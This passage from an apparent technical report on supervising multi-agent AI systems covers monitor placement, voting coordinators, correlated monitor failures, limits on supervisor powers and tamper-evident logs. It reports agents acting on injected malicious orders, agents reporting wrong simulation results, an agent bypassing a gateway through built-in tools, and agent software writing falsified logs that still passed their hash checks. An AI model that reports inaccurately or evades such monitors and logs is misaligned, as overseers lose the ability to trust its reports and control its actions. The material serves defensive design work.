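| Gosmar and Dahl | Distributed: sentinels inspect messages and report incidents | Central: a coordinator sets the rules and the response | Mostly distributed: sentinels filter messages, while the coordinator can revoke access |
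| Airlock | Central: every site sends its log to one coordinator | Central for containment, local for permission checks | Distributed: a control program at each site |

The Coalition wants a distributed supervisor but also a "central observability hub". The two are compatible if only observation is centralised. Some decisions would be local, because the proposal includes checkpoints that evaluate each request between agents before delivering it. The proposal does not specify who decides when the specialised agents disagree.

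In the design by Gosmar and Dahl, the coordinator writes the detection rules, thresholds and privacy settings and sends them to the sentinels. The sentinels report incidents back, and the coordinator may then change the rules or quarantine an agent. For systems that use the Open Floor Protocol, a standard for conversations between agents from different vendors, Gosmar and Dahl suggest that the agent managing turns could also be the coordinator. The supervisor would then also be responsible for keeping the conversation moving.

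Airlock divides decisions by how much information they need. Each site's control program checks permissions on its own, but only the coordinator can trace a fault and choose where to cut, because it has every site's logs.

All three designs act mostly in many places, because a stop has to take effect wherever an agent's calls pass through. They differ mainly in where they observe and decide.

### What a central view makes enforceable

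Control engineers have worked out which rules a supervisor can enforce when it sees only part of a system. *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1987) models a system that produces events one at a time. A supervisor can block some of these events but cannot cause any. For example, a gateway can block a payment but cannot stop a stranger from sending an email.

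Enforcing a rule exactly means blocking everything the rule forbids and nothing else. A supervisor that sees every event can do this if it can block every event that could break the rule. For example, it can enforce "no payments after an email from a blacklisted address" by blocking the payments, but it cannot enforce "no emails from a blacklisted address" because it cannot block incoming emails.

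Rudie and Wonham (1992), in *Think Globally, Act Locally*, extended the theory to several supervisors that cannot communicate. Each supervisor sees some events and can block some, and an event goes ahead unless a supervisor blocks it. The group can enforce a rule exactly only if the rule is also co-observable, which means that whenever the next event would break the rule, at least one supervisor that can block it has seen enough to know that it should.

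In symbols, let L be the set of histories that can occur, K the set of permitted ones, and P_i(s) the part of history s that supervisor i sees. For every s in K and every blockable event σ:

sσ ∈ L \ K ⇒ ∃i that can block σ, such that ∀s′ ∈ K: P_i(s′) = P_i(s) ⇒ s′σ ∉ K

The last part means that σ is forbidden after every permitted history that looks the same to supervisor i, so blocking it is never a mistake.

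Suppose agents A and B share a folder, and B may not send anything outside once A has read a secret. A file monitor can detect what A reads but has no control over B, while a mail monitor can block B's outgoing messages but cannot detect what A reads.

| What has happened | What the file monitor has seen | What the mail monitor has seen | May B send? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Yes |
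| A has read the secret | The read | Nothing | No |

The rule is not co-observable, because only the mail monitor can block B's message and the two histories look the same to it. The file monitor can tell them apart but cannot block the message. If the mail monitor lets messages through, the secret may leak, and if it blocks them, it also stops harmless messages sent before A has read anything.

The monitors can fix this by sharing one bit. The file monitor sets the bit to 0 at the start and changes it to 1 when A reads the secret. This lets the mail monitor distinguish the two histories, and it blocks B's messages whenever the bit is 1.

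The repair works only if the bit arrives in time. If it takes 200 milliseconds, B could send the secret in that time. The file monitor can prevent this by holding A's read until the mail monitor confirms that it has the new value, but then the file monitor must be able to delay reads as well as observe them.

The link between the monitors may also fail. The mail monitor could then keep sending and risk a leak, or stop and block healthy work. A lease makes it stop automatically. The mail monitor may send only while it has a recent statement that the bit is 0, and each statement expires after, say, ten seconds. If the file monitor cannot reach the mail monitor, it delays A's read for ten seconds so that the last statement expires first.

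A central supervisor that receives both records needs no special bit. Sharing bits requires much less traffic, but the designer has to know in advance which facts the other monitors will need. That is feasible for a rule about one secret file, but in a salami attack nobody knows beforehand which of the harmless-looking steps will matter. This is the strongest reason to centralize all the telemetry.

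Even complete logs may not show whether agents broke a rule if the order of events across the logs is missing. Suppose the file log contains one read and the mail log contains one message. The agents broke the rule only if the read came first, but the logs are the same in either order. In *Undecidable Problems of Decentralized Observation and Control on Regular Languages*, Tripakis (2004) studied observers that each keep a full record of the events they see and combine the records afterwards. With two or more observers, no algorithm can determine, for every finite-state system and rule, whether the combined records are enough to tell permitted histories from forbidden ones.

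A designer may still be able to settle a particular case, and algorithms exist for checking co-observability in finite-state systems. The simplest remedy is to record the order of events across the whole system, for example by sending them all through one gateway. Airlock's logs are in order within each site but not across sites, so it relies on timestamps and assumes the sites' clocks differ by only a limited amount.

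### What a central supervisor costs

Collecting all the telemetry in one place can create a bottleneck. Zhan and colleagues tested Airlock's coordinator on a workflow of 63 agents, which they divided among 16, 32 and 63 logical sites on two machines. At 63 sites, the coordinator fell 52 to 91 seconds behind in reading the logs, and only 1 of 22 runs was free of harmful actions after the alert. In their smart-home service, the first preventable wrong command typically came 7.6 seconds after a late alert, so a coordinator running a minute behind would have been too late to stop it.

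The overloaded coordinator still made no false claims of success. It marked alerts as undetermined when it had not read the relevant logs, never declared a fault contained, and never released a hold too early. But a coordinator cannot stop an action that happens before it reads the log entry leading to that action.

The coordinator was a single process writing to one small database, and Zhan and colleagues report that it fell behind with more than about ten agents on three machines. They suggest dividing the log intake among several processes, which would still leave the decision in one place. These figures therefore do not rule out central decisions in a large swarm.

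A central coordinator is also a single point of compromise. Airlock's guarantee holds if the coordinator crashes or receives messages late, but not if it acts for an attacker. A compromised coordinator could release tainted messages or pause every healthy agent. A standby copy would help after a crash, but if the two copies give conflicting orders, the sites cannot determine which to follow.

### How many members a vote needs

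A group of supervisors can decide by voting, but a compromised member may tell some of the others to suspend an agent and the rest to leave it alone. Computer scientists call this a Byzantine fault, after *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which compares unreliable computers to generals who may be traitors. A group generally needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f compromised ones.

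The number follows from counting votes. Suppose a group has n members, of which up to f may be faulty. The group cannot wait for all n votes, because the faulty members may never vote, so it has to be able to decide with n − f. Two conflicting decisions, each with n − f votes, must have at least this many voters in common:

2(n − f) − n = n − 2f

Suppose a group of n supervisors has at most f faulty members, and each decision needs n − f votes. Any two decisions then share at least n − 2f voters. An honest member never votes for two conflicting decisions, so both cannot pass if the shared voters outnumber the faulty members. This requires n − 2f > f, or n ≥ 3f + 1.

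| Faulty members tolerated (f) | Members needed | Votes needed | Voters shared by any two decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | At least 2 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | At least 3 |

Three members are too few to tolerate one that sends false messages. The group would have to decide with two votes, because one member might not respond, and two conflicting decisions might share only one voter, which could be the faulty one. If members can crash but never send false messages, 2f + 1 members are enough to tolerate f crashes. Signed messages reduce the number needed if every message arrives within a known time, but an ordinary network does not guarantee that.

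The bound guarantees that honest members agree, not that they are right. Seven honest supervisors can all agree to suspend an innocent agent.

### Enclawed, a supervisor that votes

*A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (Metere, 2026) describes Enclawed, a system that distributes observing, deciding and acting. Metere works at Enclawed, Inc., which makes the system and the hardware keys it uses.

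Enclawed supervises agents that run scientific simulations on computer clusters, where a single command can commit thousands of hours of machine time. A simulation consists of many processes running in parallel, often on different machines. The system works as follows:

1. **Launch gate.** Fixed rules check the text of every command an agent issues to start a job. The gate refuses any launch that breaks the site's policy and any that it cannot fully interpret. Metere uses no language model here, because an attacker might persuade it too.
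2. **Voting coordinators.** Several coordinators keep a shared record of the members, the rules in force and the current leases. They add to it about once a second, and each addition needs enough votes. With four coordinators, it needs three.
3. **Signed heartbeats and leases.** Each process regularly sends a signed message about the state of its machine's hardware key. If the key reports no tampering, the coordinators grant the process a short lease. Heartbeats carry increasing numbers, so an attacker cannot reuse an old one.
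4. **Hardware keys.** A device attached to the machine holds the signing key and never releases it. An attacker who takes over the machine cannot copy the key.
5. **Pausing and killing.** A small control program around each process checks the lease ten times a second. It pauses the process when the lease expires and resumes it when a new one arrives. If the hardware key reports tampering or the coordinators expel the process, the control program kills it.

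A process counts its lease from when it sent the heartbeat, not from when the reply arrived, so it always stops before the lease expires by the coordinators' count. If too few coordinators remain to reach a decision, they renew no leases and every process pauses.

If a coordinator signs two conflicting decisions, the signatures are evidence for removing it. Enclawed builds on the Tendermint voting protocol, in which colluding members can produce two conflicting decisions without any of them signing two votes in the same round. Metere therefore added a voting step in which each coordinator signs one final statement for each new entry in the record. Metere had a program search all 90 million states of a simplified model in which two of four coordinators were faulty. Every conflict it found left signed evidence against both faulty coordinators.

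Metere then ran twelve scenarios, one of them without an attack, on a simulation with 16 processes and four coordinators. The system behaved as intended in all of them, including these:

| Event | Outcome |
|---|---|
| One coordinator crashes | The simulation continues without a pause |
| Two coordinators crash | All 16 processes pause 3.2 seconds later and resume 1.3 seconds after the coordinators restart |
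| One coordinator signs conflicting votes | The others remove it and continue |
| Two coordinators sign conflicting final statements | The others remove both and continue |
| Two coordinators withhold their votes | All 16 processes pause and wait for an operator |
| An outsider resends 623 old heartbeats | No process gets a new lease |

Supervision did not measurably slow the computation and added about three seconds to the start of each job. In a separate test, Metere unplugged the hardware key that all 16 processes depended on. The first process died 0.3 seconds later, and the rest followed.

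Metere also tested Enclawed with 16 agents running on Gemma 4, each assigned to run a small physics simulation. Two agents found malicious orders in notes they had to read, and two had the orders in their own instructions. Over five runs, these four agents attempted 24 forbidden launches. The gate blocked all 24 and allowed all 108 legitimate launches.

The voting played no part in stopping those launches. In the run that Metere details agent by agent, all four attacked agents kept their leases throughout. A clean heartbeat shows that nobody has tampered with the hardware key, but not whether the agent is following a stranger's orders. The vote protects the record of permissions from a dishonest coordinator, while detecting compromised agents depends on other parts of the system. Metere accepts that agreement does not make a judgment correct, so the coordinators record only facts that anyone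 can check from signatures.

The gate did not check the agents' results either. In the same run, 15 of the 16 agents simulated the temperature they were given, but only five reported a pressure within 1% of the value in their own logs. The other reports gave wrong pressures or none, although Enclawed had properly authorised the jobs.

All the coordinators and processes ran on one machine, so the tests did not include a real network or an attacker who delays messages. The attacks followed fixed scripts. The tests with agents used keys stored in software, because Metere ran them before attaching the hardware key. A later attempt to repeat them with the hardware key overloaded the device, which could produce only about 20 signatures a second, and eight processes paused for about a second. Metere expects each machine in a real cluster to have its own key.

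By default, the control program runs under the same user account as the job it controls, so anything that takes over the account can stop the control program, and the job then continues without a lease. This part of Enclawed is out-of-band only if the operator runs it under a separate account, which requires extra privileges. Voting gives little protection against a stolen administrator key, because an administrator's approval is enough to add or remove coordinators.

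Small groups of coordinators stall easily. Enclawed can start with two coordinators, but in a group of two or three, every member must approve everything. In an early test, a third coordinator joined before its program was ready, and the whole swarm halted. Metere now requires new coordinators to prove they are running before they join.

### Covering more ground

Extra supervisors can help without voting if each watches a different area. In *Enforcement Agents*, Tamang and Bora (2025) simulated six drones guarding the centre of a map, including one that ignored approaching enemies. They tested zero, one or two "enforcement agents", which flew among the drones and operated independently. When an enforcement agent noticed a drone ignoring a nearby enemy, it reset the drone to normal behaviour. A run succeeded if no enemy reached the centre within 1,200 steps.

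| Enforcement agents | Runs in which they reset the faulty drone, of 30 | Successful runs, of 30 | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 7.4% |
| 2 | 19 | 8 | 26.7% |

The middle two columns come from the study's log of individual runs. One success in 30 is 3.3%, not the reported 7.4%, and Tamang and Bora do not explain the difference. Two enforcement agents performed better than one by either figure.

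The benefit seems too large to come from the second agent's extra coverage alone. Two agents searching independently, each with the single agent's success rate, would have reset the drone in 7 or 8 of the 30 runs, but these two did so in 19. With so few runs, chance may explain part of the gap, but the two agents may also have differed from the single one in some way the study does not describe. Of the 19 runs in which they reset the drone, 11 still failed.

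These drones followed simple rules and did not use language models. The experiment supports having enough observers to cover a swarm, but it did not test whether having them vote helps, because the enforcement agents were never compromised and never had to agree.

### When supervisors miss the same attacks

Several supervisors may also watch the same agents, so that one catches what another misses. Suppose three supervisors each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, all three will miss only 0.1% of attacks (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if a flaw they share causes half of each supervisor's misses, that flaw alone lets 5% of attacks past all three.

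More generally, let m be the share of attacks that each monitor misses and c the share that all of them miss because of the shared flaw. If the remaining misses are independent, k monitors together miss

c + (1 − c) × ((m − c) / (1 − c))^k

With m = 0.10, c = 0.05 and k = 3, the result is 5.01%, so about 50 out of 1,000 attacks get through instead of 1. Adding more monitors with the same flaw cannot bring the figure below 5%.

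The effect also depends on how many monitors must raise an alarm before the supervisor acts. In the table, each monitor flags 2% of harmless messages, independently of the others.

| Alarms needed | Attacks missed if misses are independent | Attacks missed with the shared flaw | Harmless messages that trigger a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 0.1% | 5.0% | 5.9% |
| At least two of three | 2.8% | 5.8% | 0.12% |
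| All three | 27.1% | 19.2% | 0.0008% |

If the monitors share the flaw, acting on a single alarm catches only slightly more attacks than requiring two, but it triggers about fifty times as many false responses, so a majority vote is better for a disruptive response such as quarantine. If the misses are independent, the choice is harder, because acting on a single alarm reduces misses from 2.8% to 0.1%.

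Experience with ordinary software suggests that designers should not assume that multiple supervisors will fail independently. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program from the same specification, without working together, and then ran a million tests on each version. Most versions rarely failed, and six never did. But at least two versions failed together in 1,255 tests, far more than independent failures would produce, and in two of those tests eight versions failed. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are difficult for everyone, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

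Language models may share even more, because companies train them on similar text. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites a comparison of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues, in which two models that both answered a question wrongly gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. This points to shared errors, but it does not give the value of c for a group of monitors. A monitor that answers only "attack" or "safe" has just one wrong answer for each attack, so two monitors that miss the same attack always give the same answer. An operator needs to know how often two monitors miss the same attack, which the 60% figure does not measure.

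The operator can measure how often the monitors all fail together by running them on the same attacks and counting the attacks that every monitor misses. With 1,000 attacks, the difference between 1 joint miss and 50 would be obvious. The test attacks need to include kinds that the monitors' developers did not foresee, because the monitors may share a blind spot for those attacks.

Monitors can also lose their independence by conferring. Gosmar and Dahl suggest that several sentinels could reach a consensus when checking facts. But language models tend to move towards the majority view, so *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends hiding the other agents' answers from each agent until it has given its own. Supervisors should likewise vote before they see one another's verdicts.

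The rule of 3f + 1 members gives no protection against a shared flaw. It assumes that at most f members are faulty, but if every coordinator runs the same program, one bug can affect all of them at once. Enclawed had such a bug. When Metere started 16 agents together, each tried to take control of the machine's only hardware key. The key's replies got lost, and all 16 agents halted although nobody had tampered with anything. This failure was safe because the agents stopped, but a shared bug that made every coordinator accept false heartbeats would be unsafe.

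### Swarms with several owners

A company can choose between one supervisor and many only if it has the right to supervise all the agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government in August 2026, distinguishes three tiers of deployment by the minimum governance that interacting agents share:

- Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent.
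- Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules, but each governs only its own agents.
- In open environments, agents deal with unknown counterparties and no central authority exists. Common rules apply only where participants adopt them voluntarily.

These tiers limit what a supervisor can do.

| Tier | What it can observe | What it can decide | Whom it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
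| Singular | Everything the organisation records | The response for the whole swarm | Any agent |
| Federated | Its own agents, and whatever the others agree to share | The response for its own agents, and a share in joint decisions | Its own agents; the operator of a shared platform may also be able to exclude others |
| Open | Its own agents and their exchanges with outsiders | Whether its own agents continue the contact | Only its own agents |

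The Coalition's swarm in the 2 a.m. incident belongs to the singular tier. It would leave that tier if the on-call agent asked a cloud provider's support agent for help, because the company would have no right to read the support agent's memory or suspend its account. Companies can change tiers without noticing. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that a service built for human customers changes tier when a customer sends an agent instead. An agent that a vendor runs on a company's behalf still counts as the company's own, although the company may depend on the vendor for the agent's logs.

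Most companies do not yet face the full problem. In interviews up to mid-2026, the Gradient Institute found that few companies deliberately connected agents to one another, and it did not yet see them linking agents across several business functions. In the July 2026 incident, agents connected without anyone intending it, but a single company owned all the attacking agents and could stop them.

Sharing even the one bit is harder when the agents have different owners. Suppose A belongs to a supplier and B to its customer. The supplier's file monitor would have to notify the customer's mail monitor when A reads the secret, and the notice itself might reveal something confidential. The customer would have to trust the bit's accuracy, and the supplier would have to trust the customer to block B's messages. A contract can require accurate notices and blocking, but neither company can check the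 other's monitor without access to that monitor's records.

Companies could also vote through coordinators like Enclawed's. With two companies, every decision needs both votes, so either can halt the swarm by withholding its vote. With four companies that each run one coordinator, no single company can force or block a decision, but two together can still halt the swarm. If one company runs two of the four coordinators, it can halt the swarm alone, so f has to count all the coordinators that one company controls. Metere's tests had a single operator, so they do not show how this voting would work between competitors.

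Tracing a fault also becomes harder. A system like Airlock could follow a faulty output to the company's boundary and hold it there, but it would have no record of what the other company's agents did with output they had already received. Limiting the damage would depend on quickly warning the other company and on that company's own supervisor. In an open environment, there may be nobody to warn. A supervisor can refuse further contact with the outside agent, but the agent keeps running, and its owner can send it back under a new identity.

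## Limiting the supervisor's powers and protecting it from compromise

Any supervisor that can suspend agents is itself dangerous. The Coalition for Secure AI concedes that its supervisor would be the most privileged component in the system, and that an attacker who compromised it would control the oversight. It proposes isolating the supervisor's logs and configuration and making them unalterable. This makes the supervisor harder to tamper with but does not limit the harm a compromised one could do.

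A supervisor needs protection that makes it hard to capture, because attackers target overseers. It also needs constraints that limit the harm it can do when it is wrong or an attacker controls it. Even without an attacker, a monitor can do enormous damage. A supervisor can have either without the other. A supervisor on a sealed server that can delete any account is well protected but barely constrained, while one on an ordinary laptop that can only pause an agent for a minute is constrained but poorly protected.

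### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike's Falcon is a security program that watches computers for signs of attack and blocks malicious software. On Windows, part of Falcon runs in the kernel, where a fault can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that it runs there so that Falcon can observe activity across the machine, block a malicious program as it acts, and start before ordinary programs do.

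CrowdStrike sends new detection rules to its Falcon software on customers' machines as configuration files. In February 2024 it introduced a type of rule with 21 fields, but Falcon's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The error stayed hidden because every earlier rule of this type accepted anything in the last field, so Falcon never tried to read the missing value. On 19 July, a new rule required a specific value there. CrowdStrike's checking tool approved the rule because it was built to expect all 21 values. Falcon then tried to read past the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

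CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024) states that the company released the file at 04:09 UTC and corrected it at 05:27, and that no cyberattack was involved. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file crashed about 8.5 million machines that received it in those 78 minutes. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them ran critical services. About 99% of Falcon installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the release.

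A limit on how many machines an update could reach at once would have helped in the CrowdStrike outage. Better protection against intruders would not have prevented it, because the faulty file came from CrowdStrike, which was authorized to send it. CrowdStrike has since started sending new rules to a small test group first and then to successively larger groups, with a waiting period at each stage. If the July file had gone first to 1% of the affected machines, and the crashes had stopped the rollout there, about 85,000 machines would have failed instead of 8.5 million. But a rule against a new attack now takes longer to reach everyone.

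Microsoft responded by limiting the damage a faulty security product can do. CIO Dive reports that the company decided to require gradual rollouts for security updates. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced a private trial of a platform that runs security products outside the kernel, like ordinary applications. A crash there should stop only the security product, leaving the computer running but unmonitored.

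### Five limits and their costs

A designer can constrain a supervisor of AI agents in similar ways.

| Limit | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor can remove permissions but never grant or use them | A captured supervisor paying an invoice, changing code or giving an attacker access | Somebody else has to restore permissions early if a suspension was a mistake |
| Suspensions expire unless the supervisor renews them | A forgotten mistake keeping an agent out of work for days | A compromised agent returns if nobody acts in time |
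| The supervisor can suspend only a set number of agents per hour | A false alarm or an attacker shutting down the swarm within seconds | A large outbreak can spread faster than the supervisor can suspend agents |
| A general halt needs approval from two people | One mistaken or dishonest person stopping everything | Delay, especially at night |
| Every action needs a recorded reason | Suspensions that nobody can review | Extra storage, and a risk of copying sensitive text into the log |

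These limits have to be enforced outside the supervisor, because an attacker who controls the supervisor could switch off a limit in its code. The identity system that carries out the suspensions should count them and refuse any above the cap. It should also refuse any request that lacks a reason.

The limits also depend on each other. A suspended agent recovers its permissions when the suspension expires, so the supervisor doesn't need the power to grant them. But a compromised supervisor could renew the same suspensions forever, so each renewal should count towards the hourly cap.

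A reason is most useful when a reviewer can check it against the facts. In Metere's tests of Enclawed, the system that governs agents' simulation jobs, one refusal read "64 ranks exceeds maxRanks 1", which anyone with the command and the policy can confirm. An entry such as "suspicious behaviour" would satisfy the requirement to give a reason, but a reviewer couldn't check it.

None of the five limits stops a compromised supervisor from doing nothing while agents cause harm, or from leaking what it reads. The Coalition's supervisor would read every agent's prompts and memory. A designer can reduce the risk of leaks by blocking the supervisor's outgoing connections except those for verdicts and logs. Inaction is harder to prevent, because no rule about permitted actions can make a compromised supervisor raise an alarm.

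### A captured supervisor in a swarm of 1,000 agents

In this example with invented numbers, an attacker captures the supervisor of 1,000 agents and wants to stop as many as possible. A cap limits the supervisor to suspending 20 agents in any 60 minutes, and each suspension lasts four hours. Staff regain control after three hours.

| | No cap | Cap of 20 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Agents stopped in the first hour | 1,000 | 20 |
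| Most agents stopped at any one time | 1,000 | 60 |
| Agent-hours lost in three hours | 3,000 | 120 |

The figures with the cap assume that the attacker uses the whole allowance at the start of each hour, so the three groups of 20 agents lose three, two and one hours respectively. In a longer attack, the number of agents stopped at once would level off at 80, because suspensions expire after four hours.

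The cap cuts the lost agent-hours by 96%, but the attacker can still choose which agents to stop. If only 20 agents can approve payments, suspending them stops all payments. An operator could add a limit for each role, such as requiring human approval to suspend more than half of the agents that do the same job.

The same cap gets in the way during a real outbreak. In the earlier illustration of spread, each compromised agent misled an average of 1.2 others an hour, and those began misleading others immediately. At that rate, the number of compromised agents grows by a factor of e^1.2, or about 3.3, every hour. If the supervisor suspends C agents at the start of each hour, then I compromised agents become

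3.3 × (I − C)

an hour later. With C = 20, the outbreak shrinks if it starts with 28 agents or fewer and grows if it starts with more. From 30 agents, the supervisor suspends 20, and the remaining 10 become about 33. It suspends another 20, and the remaining 13 become about 43.

The supervisor therefore needs a way around the cap, and the general halt provides one. If two people approve the halt within 30 minutes, the 10 agents left after the first round of suspensions will have grown to only about 18. About 700 agents took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Suspending them under a cap of 20 an hour would have taken 35 hours, even if no others had joined.

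### Separate machines and simpler input

The most basic protection is to keep the supervisor's rules and keys on a machine that the agents cannot log in to. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway built this way. Each user signs every message with a secret key. The gateway checks the signature, refuses old or repeated messages, and looks up what that user may do. An agent that claims in text that the owner approved a payment still cannot produce the owner's signature.

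Kodathala tried eight attack scenarios on 15 language models. The models tested in full refused 38% to 100% of the attacks on their own, and no attack succeeded once the gateway checked each call. In a separate banking test, the gateway blocked all seven calls that served the attacker, but it also blocked one legitimate payment to a new recipient. Kodathala designed the gateway and chose the scenarios, so the zero success rate applies to the kinds of attack the gateway was built for.

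However, when Kodathala left two agent programs' built-in tools switched on, the model used those tools for the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway. An attacker who fully compromises the gateway's machine also defeats the design. Running the supervisor on a separate machine protects it from the agents, but that machine still needs protection from everyone else, including the company's own administrators.

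A supervisor is also easier to protect if it reads less free text. In the status reports that Gosmar and colleagues propose, short codes such as "quota-exhausted" explain a change of state. A fixed rule can act on these codes without interpreting prose. But the format also lets agents add a short description after the code, and software vendors can add their own fields. A supervisor that uses a language model should discard both before the model reads the report.

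A supervisor cannot tell from codes alone that a diagnosis is wrong or that several individually harmless requests are harmful together. To make those judgments, some component has to read what the agents wrote, and that component should hold no credentials.

### Records that nobody can quietly change

A supervisor's log needs protection because it is the evidence for judging both the agents and the supervisor. Write-once storage prevents entries from being changed or deleted for a set period. A hash chain makes changes detectable but does not prevent them. It works even if somebody bypasses the storage system or copies the log elsewhere.

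A hash function turns any text into a short code, and even a small change to the text produces a different code. In a chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

h_i = H( entry_i , h_(i−1) )

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a log that uses the SHA-256 hash function and starts from a fixed value. A checking program recalculates every hash in order and reports the first mismatch.

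In a toy version, each entry is a number and the starting hash is 1. Each new hash is the last two digits of the previous hash times 7 plus the entry. Suppose somebody later changes the second entry from 45 to 40.

| Entry | Original value | Recorded hash | Correct hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 19 | 19 |
| 2 | 45 | 78 | 73 |
| 3 | 30 | 76 | 41 |

The checker calculates 73 for the second entry, finds 78 on file and reports the mismatch. If the intruder also replaces 78 with 73, the third hash no longer matches. To hide the change, the intruder has to recalculate every later hash, and the chain then ends in 41 instead of 76. Anyone who kept a copy of the original 76 can tell that the log has changed. With the toy function, adding 100 to an entry leaves its hash the same, but nobody knows a practical way to change an entry without changing its SHA-256 hash.

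The outside copy is essential because an intruder who can rewrite the whole log can also recalculate the whole chain. Kodathala acknowledges that only an external record of the latest hash would reveal this. It also matters who holds that record, because if the same organisation runs the log and its safeguards, outsiders still have to trust that organisation, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out. Checking against an outside copy can require little data. *Right to History* (2026) cites work by Crosby and Wallach in which a log of 80 million events, with its hashes arranged as a tree, needed only 3 kilobytes of proof.

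A hash chain cannot reveal that an entry was false from the start, or that an event never reached the log. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* with aider, a program that runs coding agents. They added a hash chain to aider's log and then made aider write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

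Such gaps also occur without interference. SWE-agent, another program for running coding agents, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, the program rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This or a similar omission occurred in 19 of 28 runs with one model, and the logs contained no sign of it.

Dai and colleagues found the omissions by keeping a second record outside the agent's software, at the points where the software called the model and acted on its surroundings, and comparing it with the agent's own log. An entry missing from the agent's log pointed to an omission, and one found only there pointed to a fabrication. In a test whose rules they had fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 altered records and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered ones.

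The same method can check a supervisor. The identity system keeps its own list of the suspensions it has carried out, which an auditor can compare with the supervisor's log. A suspension that appears only in the identity system's list has no recorded reason, and one that appears only in the supervisor's log never took effect.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, explains why a claim about such records is easier to disprove than to support. Suppose a company says that its supervisor recorded a reason for every suspension in March. If the auditor has the complete log of reasons, a single suspension without a reason disproves the claim. To support the claim, the auditor also needs evidence that the list of suspensions is complete. If part of a log is missing, the auditor may be unable to tell whether the claim is true. Zhao recommends naming the missing record rather than treating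 the gap as a violation.

Neither list would contain attacks that the supervisor ignored. To find them, the operator could run a different detector over a sample of the stored telemetry, or insert harmless test faults and check that the supervisor raises an alert.

### Attestation and a small core

Attestation lets one machine check what software another is running. When the supervisor starts, protected hardware hashes the supervisor's code and signs the hash with a key that never leaves the device. The identity system accepts the supervisor's suspension orders only if the hash matches that of the approved version. This check exposes an intruder who has replaced the code.

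The Coalition notes that attestation can prove an agent's initial state, including its code, prompt, model and tools, but that the agent's behaviour becomes unpredictable once it starts work. The same limit applies to a supervisor that relies on a language model, because attestation confirms which model is running but not what it will conclude from the next message. If the supervisor applies fixed rules instead, an auditor who knows its code and rules can determine how it will respond to any recorded input.

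An approved version may also be faulty. CrowdStrike's July file came through the normal channel, so a check of its origin would have accepted it. A check limited to code would not have covered it, because it was configuration data. Attestation of a supervisor should therefore cover its rules and thresholds as well as its program.

Both checks are easier if very little of the supervisor needs to be trusted. A small core could hold the credential for suspending agents and accept only an agent's identifier, a reason code and a duration. It would check each request against the cap, pass the order to the identity system and write the log entry. The detectors, language models and dashboards would run elsewhere and could only send requests to the core. Even a badly faulty detector could then cause at most 20 mistaken suspensions an hour. The core would also be small enough to test thoroughly, as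 Anderson required of a reference monitor. CrowdStrike's kernel component was much harder to test because it had to interpret a constantly changing set of detection rules.

### When the supervisor stops working

Even a well-protected supervisor will sometimes crash or lose its connection. The agents can then either stop until it returns (failing closed) or carry on unwatched (failing open).

Let q be the chance that unwatched agents cause a serious loss in the next hour, H the size of that loss, and S the cost of stopping them for the hour. Stopping is better on average when

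qH > S

Suppose agents send payments for a bank and, without supervision, have a 1 in 1,000 chance each hour of wrongly sending $5 million. The expected loss is $5,000 an hour. If delaying payments costs $2,000 in the first hour, the agents should stop. But the cost of delay rises as wages and rent arrive late. If it reaches $8,000 in the fifth hour, letting the agents resume would be cheaper on average than keeping them stopped, and having staff send the urgent payments might be cheaper still.

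In a hospital, stopping an agent can be more dangerous than leaving it running, from the first minute. If an agent passes patients' alarms to nurses, S includes the harm to a patient whose alarm nobody receives. That agent should keep running, with an ordinary alarm system as a backup. But an agent that changes prescriptions should stop, because a doctor can make the change by hand and a wrong dose could kill someone. The CrowdStrike outage left customers without access to healthcare or banking, according to TRT World's *Faulty CrowdStrike update affected 8.5M Windows devices* (2024).

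It therefore makes more sense to choose for each action than for a whole organisation.

| Service | Continue without the supervisor | Stop until it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | Show balances, accept payment requests and put them in a queue | Send money, change a recipient's account number |
| Hospital | Pass on alarms, display medication records | Change prescriptions, delete records |

The Coalition for Secure AI (2025) likewise recommends matching the response to the risk of the work, and lists falling back to limited, predictable functions as an alternative to halting. Gosmar and colleagues suggest moving agents into a sandbox when their monitor goes silent, until monitoring resumes. Enclawed's rules always allow reversible actions, but allow irreversible ones only under a current lease. In practice, however, its control program pauses the whole process when the lease runs out,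 so reversible work stops as well.

q also depends on why the supervisor is down. A planned update reveals little about the agents, but an unexplained failure may be part of an attack, in which case unwatched agents are more dangerous than usual. If nobody knows the cause, the operator should assume a higher q and stop more risky actions.

### Who watches the supervisor?

Adding a second supervisor to watch the first raises the question of who watches the second. The problem comes from four premises, each of which sounds reasonable:

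1. Any component that can do serious harm needs another component to watch it while it runs.
2. A component that watches a dangerous one can itself do serious harm, by misusing its power or by failing to act.
3. No component may watch itself, either directly or through a chain of others that leads back to it.
4. A system has a finite number of components.

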